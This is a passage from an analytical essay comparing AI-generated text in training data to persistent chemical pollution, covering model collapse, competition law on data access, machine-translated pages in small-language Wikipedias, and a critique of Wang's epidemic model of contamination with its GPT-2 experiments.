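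### What a developer can undo

Cleaning up a persistent chemical works only where it is concentrated, such as in the soil around a factory, and stopping its release reduces the harm slowly. Governments agreed in 1987 to reduce the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer, and later to phase them out, but the layer takes decades to recover. Cousins and colleagues cite an estimate that PCB contamination cost the European Union up to €75.3 billion between 1971 and 2018.

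An AI developer can retrain on older or better-filtered text, which is much easier than cleaning up a pollutant. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports, from theory and experiments, that repeated training can survive contamination as long as every round includes some real data.

Maurice Chiodo, who studies the ethics of mathematical technologies at the University of Cambridge, is less hopeful. Landymore quotes him in *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet* as saying that cleaning the data would be "prohibitively expensive, probably impossible". Chiodo also said it was unclear how serious model collapse would be.

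Chiodo is right if cleaning means sorting every page correctly. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) assumes that nobody can be certain where any individual example came from. Detectors and watermarks both miss a good deal of AI-generated text, and human readers don't solve the problem. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large multilingual collection of web text, native or fluent speakers marked documents that seemed unnatural because they contained features such as search-engine word lists, boilerplate or obvious machine translation. One Czech annotator marked 34 per cent of the text and another 1 per cent. Many pages also have no single origin, because a person and a model wrote them together.

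Developers can manage without certainty, though. In the linear model of collapse, the error barely increases when 5% of the training set is still AI-generated.

The gap in recent knowledge is harder to fill. A developer could combine an old archive with newer text from sources it trusts, but such text is becoming harder to get. Fagan (2026), in *Training Data Governance*, describes how AI summaries in search results have sharply cut visits to the sites they draw on, and how publishers have responded with paywalls, restrictions and lawsuits. Some sites may stop publishing, and retraining cannot recover knowledge that was never written down.

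That loss would be as permanent as any chemical damage, but it would result from lost readers and income, so removing AI-generated text from training sets would not prevent it. Screening can only address damage to models, most of which is reversible once somebody notices it. The exceptions are errors that nobody notices and subjects on which too few human-written pages survive to train a better model.

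### Who gets to choose

Developers can choose what their models take in, unlike fish in a polluted river, and they already discard more than half of a typical crawl. They also have a reason to choose well, because a developer whose chatbot fills the web with bad text will find some of it in its own next crawl, whereas a factory that pollutes a river mostly harms other people. According to Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, a model that might collapse is also a less attractive product and could expose its maker to legal claims.

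This incentive is weaker than it looks, because much of the bad text ends up in competitors' crawls. Burden, Chiodo and their co-authors, who include the law professors Herbert Zech and Rupprecht Podszun, build a legal argument on that imbalance:

1. Training on model output may make models worse, and nobody can reliably remove it from text collected after 2022.
2. Text from before 2022 is therefore an essential input, and its supply is fixed.
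3. Established companies hold a great deal of it, including private material from email, messaging and spell-checking services that newcomers cannot collect now.
4. These companies also have millions of users who rate answers, which improves their models and attracts more users.
5. Newcomers may be unable to catch up at any price, so the law should give them access.

European competition law offers three ways to gain access to another company's data. Regulators can act against exclusive contracts that stop a data owner from supplying others, or they can require a company to share data as a condition of a merger. Most disputes would have to rely on the third, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. A newcomer would have to show that the data holder is dominant and that its refusal to share shuts out competitors.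 The holder must also have no good justification for refusing, and copyright, trade secrets or privacy could each provide one.

Burden and colleagues admit that these cases are slow and very hard to win. Germany added a data-access rule in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective, perhaps because start-ups that depend on investors don't plan to spend years suing large technology companies. Drexl and Kim (2026) observe the same pattern across AI, where competition agencies have extensive concerns but have taken almost no enforcement action.

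Burden and colleagues go further and propose a "data trustee", an independent body that would store text from before 2022, collect newer text that it could verify, and charge developers for access, with discounts or free use for research. They suggest that text from 2024 may still be clean enough. They acknowledge that hackers would target such a store, that it would threaten privacy, and that someone could contaminate it on purpose.

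The weakest part of the argument is the claim that clean text is scarce. Anyone, including new developers, can download Common Crawl's snapshots from before 2022. General model collapse is also unlikely at present levels of AI-generated text, so old text is useful but not essential. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2025) argues that access to data does not currently keep competitors out, because developers can get what they need from open datasets and commercial data markets.

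Private data and user ratings are a stronger basis for concern, and contamination has little to do with either. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) attributes dominant firms' advantage to combining data from many markets and stages of development, rather than to any one dataset.

Synthetic data may not help new companies much. The law professors Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey argue that it will, because these companies could generate data they cannot collect. Cofone and colleagues reply that established companies can use the same techniques on larger collections, which contain more of the unusual cases that good synthetic data need. They expect small companies to catch up this way only rarely, except in fields such as protein folding, where the underlying principles are public. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) adds that the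 models used to generate synthetic data come almost entirely from the dominant companies, and that these companies can restrict how others use the models.

Choice is most limited in languages with few writers. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* examined the Wikipedia edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada. It estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. Wikipedia is sometimes the largest online source for such a language, so models trained on its mistakes translate badly, and people use them to add more bad pages. Some of this material comes from people trying to help. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes efforts to give these languages a larger presence online, with results "far from ideal".

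Across the web as a whole, though, Visokay and colleagues found AI-generated text about half as often on pages with no English as on English-only ones, and the gap has been widening. Their figure pools every other language, so it mostly reflects those with many pages, such as German and Spanish. A developer who discards a third of the English web still has billions of pages, but discarding two-thirds of a small Wikipedia may leave too little text to learn the language from. The developer may also employ nobody who can read the language, and the Kazakh results suggest that a standard detector could be worse than useless.

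Readers have the least choice, because they neither select nor see a model's training data. Burden and colleagues worry that checking information will become expensive, giving an advantage to people who can afford good tools. Unlike fish exposed to a pollutant, readers can compare sources, but doing so takes time and some knowledge of the subject.

A large developer working in English can mostly choose how much AI-generated text its models are exposed to. The comparison with fish is closer for speakers of Inuktitut, because they depend on models that other people train on whatever text exists in the language.

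### Text that reproduces

All DDT comes from factories, so once production stops, the total can only fall. A model that learns a mistake, however, can repeat it on thousands of new pages, and the next model may learn it from those pages. Because copies of the mistake can lead to more copies, a half-life does not describe how their number changes over time.

In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (June 2026), Wang tried to describe how contamination spreads between datasets and AI models, using equations that epidemiologists use for infectious disease. The framework has two layers, datasets and AI models, and each dataset or model is clean, contaminated or recovered. "Contaminated" means that the share of AI-generated text is high enough to do measurable damage, though Wang does not specify that level. Published text from contaminated models contaminates datasets, which then contaminate the models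 trained on them. Datasets recover through filtering, and models recover through retraining on clean data.

The number of contaminated datasets, *I*<sub>D</sub>, changes according to

d*I*<sub>D</sub>/d*t* = β<sub>D</sub> × (*I*<sub>M</sub> / *N*<sub>M</sub>) × *S*<sub>D</sub> − (γ<sub>D</sub> + μ<sub>D</sub>) × *I*<sub>D</sub>,

where *I*<sub>M</sub>/*N*<sub>M</sub> is the contaminated fraction of models and *S*<sub>D</sub> is the number of clean datasets. A matching equation covers contaminated models. Wang's baseline uses these monthly rates:

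| Rate | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| β<sub>D</sub>, contamination of datasets | 0.216 | Growth of AI-generated web text from 2023 to 2025 |
| γ<sub>D</sub>, filtering of datasets | 0.099 | Detectors that catch about 85% of AI text, on about 12% of platforms |
| μ<sub>D</sub>, datasets going out of use | 0.020 | Assumed |
| β<sub>M</sub>, contamination of models | 0.340 | Rough estimate of how often developers retrain and how much web text they use |
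| γ<sub>M</sub>, retraining on clean data | 0.060 | Rough estimate |
| μ<sub>M</sub>, retirement of models | 0.030 | Assumed |

The basic reproduction number determines whether contamination spreads from a small start:

*R*<sub>0</sub> = √(β<sub>D</sub>β<sub>M</sub> / [(γ<sub>D</sub> + μ<sub>D</sub>)(γ<sub>M</sub> + μ<sub>M</sub>)]).

With the baseline rates, this is √(0.07344 / 0.01071), or 2.62. In an otherwise clean population, one contaminated model would contaminate about six datasets before it recovered or retired, and each dataset would contaminate about 1.14 models. One model would therefore lead to about 6.9 others. The square root appears because each full cycle has two steps, from model to dataset and from dataset to model.

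Contamination dies out if *R*<sub>0</sub> is below 1 and persists if *R*<sub>0</sub> is above 1, though it need not spread to most datasets or models. In the baseline, it levels off at about 11 per cent of datasets and 19 per cent of models. In Wang's preferred version, recovered datasets and models gradually become vulnerable again. With the same equations and Wang's rate of 5 per cent a month, contamination levels off at about 25 per cent of datasets and 36 per cent of models.

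### How much the 2.62 means

Wang rightly calls the calibration illustrative. The estimate of β<sub>D</sub> comes from six values for the share of AI-generated text, which rise from 5 per cent in January 2023 to 74 per cent in April 2025. The last value is a projection from the earlier ones and is about twice the share that Dolezal and colleagues measured among new websites at the time.

Better figures would hardly change the conclusion, because the method almost guarantees it. Wang calculates β<sub>D</sub> by adding the monthly growth rate of AI-generated text to γ<sub>D</sub> and μ<sub>D</sub>. If that growth had been zero, β<sub>D</sub> would have been 0.119 and *R*<sub>0</sub> would still have been 1.94, which indicates an epidemic even though AI-generated text had stopped spreading on the web. *R*<sub>0</sub> is high mainly because Wang assumes that models pick up contamination almost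 four times as fast as they recover or retire.

Wang also drew 7,168 combinations of rates from plausible ranges and found *R*<sub>0</sub> above 1 in 98.2 per cent of them. That share depends on the chosen ranges, so it is not the probability that the real web is above the threshold. Wang's optimistic scenario gives an *R*<sub>0</sub> of 1.10 and the pessimistic one 6.63.

A deeper problem is that these equations allow only contaminated models to contaminate data. The first version of ChatGPT learned mostly from human writing, but its output was still AI-generated text. A user can produce new AI-generated pages with a chatbot whose training data was clean. For AI-generated text as a whole, the chemist's model of constant release is therefore more accurate. The epidemic model suits particular mistakes and habits, which a language model usually has to learn from its training data.

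The equations also assume that datasets and models mix evenly. Wang checked them against a simulation of 100 datasets and 50 models, and they explained about 97 per cent of the variation. When a fifth of the models had ten times the traffic of the others, the equations explained only 29 per cent. The real market looks more like the second case, because a few chatbots serve most users.

### The GPT-2 runs

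Wang also trained chains of GPT-2 models, starting each chain with a model trained on 2,000 samples of Wikipedia text. In each of seven further rounds, Wang used the latest model to generate new samples, mixed them with fresh human ones in a fixed proportion, and trained a new copy of GPT-2 on the mixture. With human text alone, perplexity stayed at 33.5. The table shows how far it rose above that level when the training data included generated text.

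| AI-generated share of each training set | Rise after one round | Rise after seven rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 15.5 | 93.5 |

Even when AI-generated text made up 75 per cent of the training data, almost three-quarters of the damage appeared in the first round. This looks like an ordinary response to a dose, followed by a slow drift. Only the chain with no human text kept getting much worse. Chains trained on Shakespeare behaved the same way, with a rise of 4 at 50 per cent AI-generated text and 187 at 100 per cent.

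Another set of runs tested whether using AI-generated text from several models, as found on the web, helps. With no human text, using five models instead of one reduced the rise from 87.6 to 85.6, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When half the text was human, the difference disappeared. Wang did not fit the equations to these runs, so the runs support the general idea that the AI-generated share matters but do not confirm the value of 2.62.

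### What a half-life leaves out

The epidemic model captures a threshold that a decay model misses. Suppose website owners delete 90 per cent of the pages that give a wrong pruning date. In a decay model, the remaining pages disappear over time. In the epidemic model, if language models copy the mistake fast enough, the number of pages grows again and the clean-up has only delayed the spread. Below that rate of copying, the mistake dies out even if nobody finds every copy.

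A single trait reaches the equivalent threshold when *qA*, the AI-generated share of the training set times the amplification factor, equals 1. The gender gap in biographies would pass this threshold only if models wrote about three-quarters or more of the text. Measuring *qA* for particular traits would be more useful than estimating one reproduction number for the whole web.

The threshold also affects which remedies work. Wang argues that having two layers, datasets and models, makes single measures more effective, but *R*<sub>0</sub> varies with the square root of each layer's contamination rate, which implies the opposite. Lowering *R*<sub>0</sub> from 2.62 to 1 would require cutting the rate for datasets alone by 85 per cent, or the rates for both datasets and models by 62 per cent each. Unlike chemicals, text can reproduce, and this can make it worse than a pollutant, though probably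 only where models already write most of the text.

### Does the reason for hazard screening hold?

Chemical regulators act on hazard alone because the harm from PBT substances is hard to predict and undo. Burden and colleagues reason similarly about text. They concede that nobody knows how badly contamination will affect future models, but argue for precaution because the damage will become steadily harder to repair.

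The concern about unpredictability applies fairly well to text. Cousins and colleagues argue that no list of tests can cover every effect a chemical might have, since the possible effects are unlimited, and the same is true of text. Before 2025, few developers would have thought to check whether lists of numbers could pass on a fondness for cats. The concern about poor reversibility applies to text only in some cases.

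| Harm | Can a developer predict it? | Can a developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower average performance | Mostly, with small training runs | Yes, by retraining |
| Inflated test scores | Partly, by comparing meanings | Yes, with fresh test questions |
| Unwanted traits | Only those it thinks to test for | Usually, once it finds them |
| Lost knowledge of rare subjects | Poorly | Only if human pages survive |
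| Errors in a language with few writers | Poorly | Hardly, because little other text exists |

The justification therefore fails for the general abilities of large models, which developers can test and restore. It is strongest for small languages and obscure subjects, where a modest amount of bad text can outweigh all the other text and developers have few other sources. The editors of a small-language Wikipedia, for example, would have good reason to refuse uncorrected machine translation without waiting for proof that it had damaged a model.

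People can also act in advance to make mistakes with text easier to correct. Libraries, archives or a data trustee can store dated human writing now, whereas nobody could have preserved a clean copy of the ocean before PCBs reached it. For most text, this precaution would be less burdensome than restricting what people publish.
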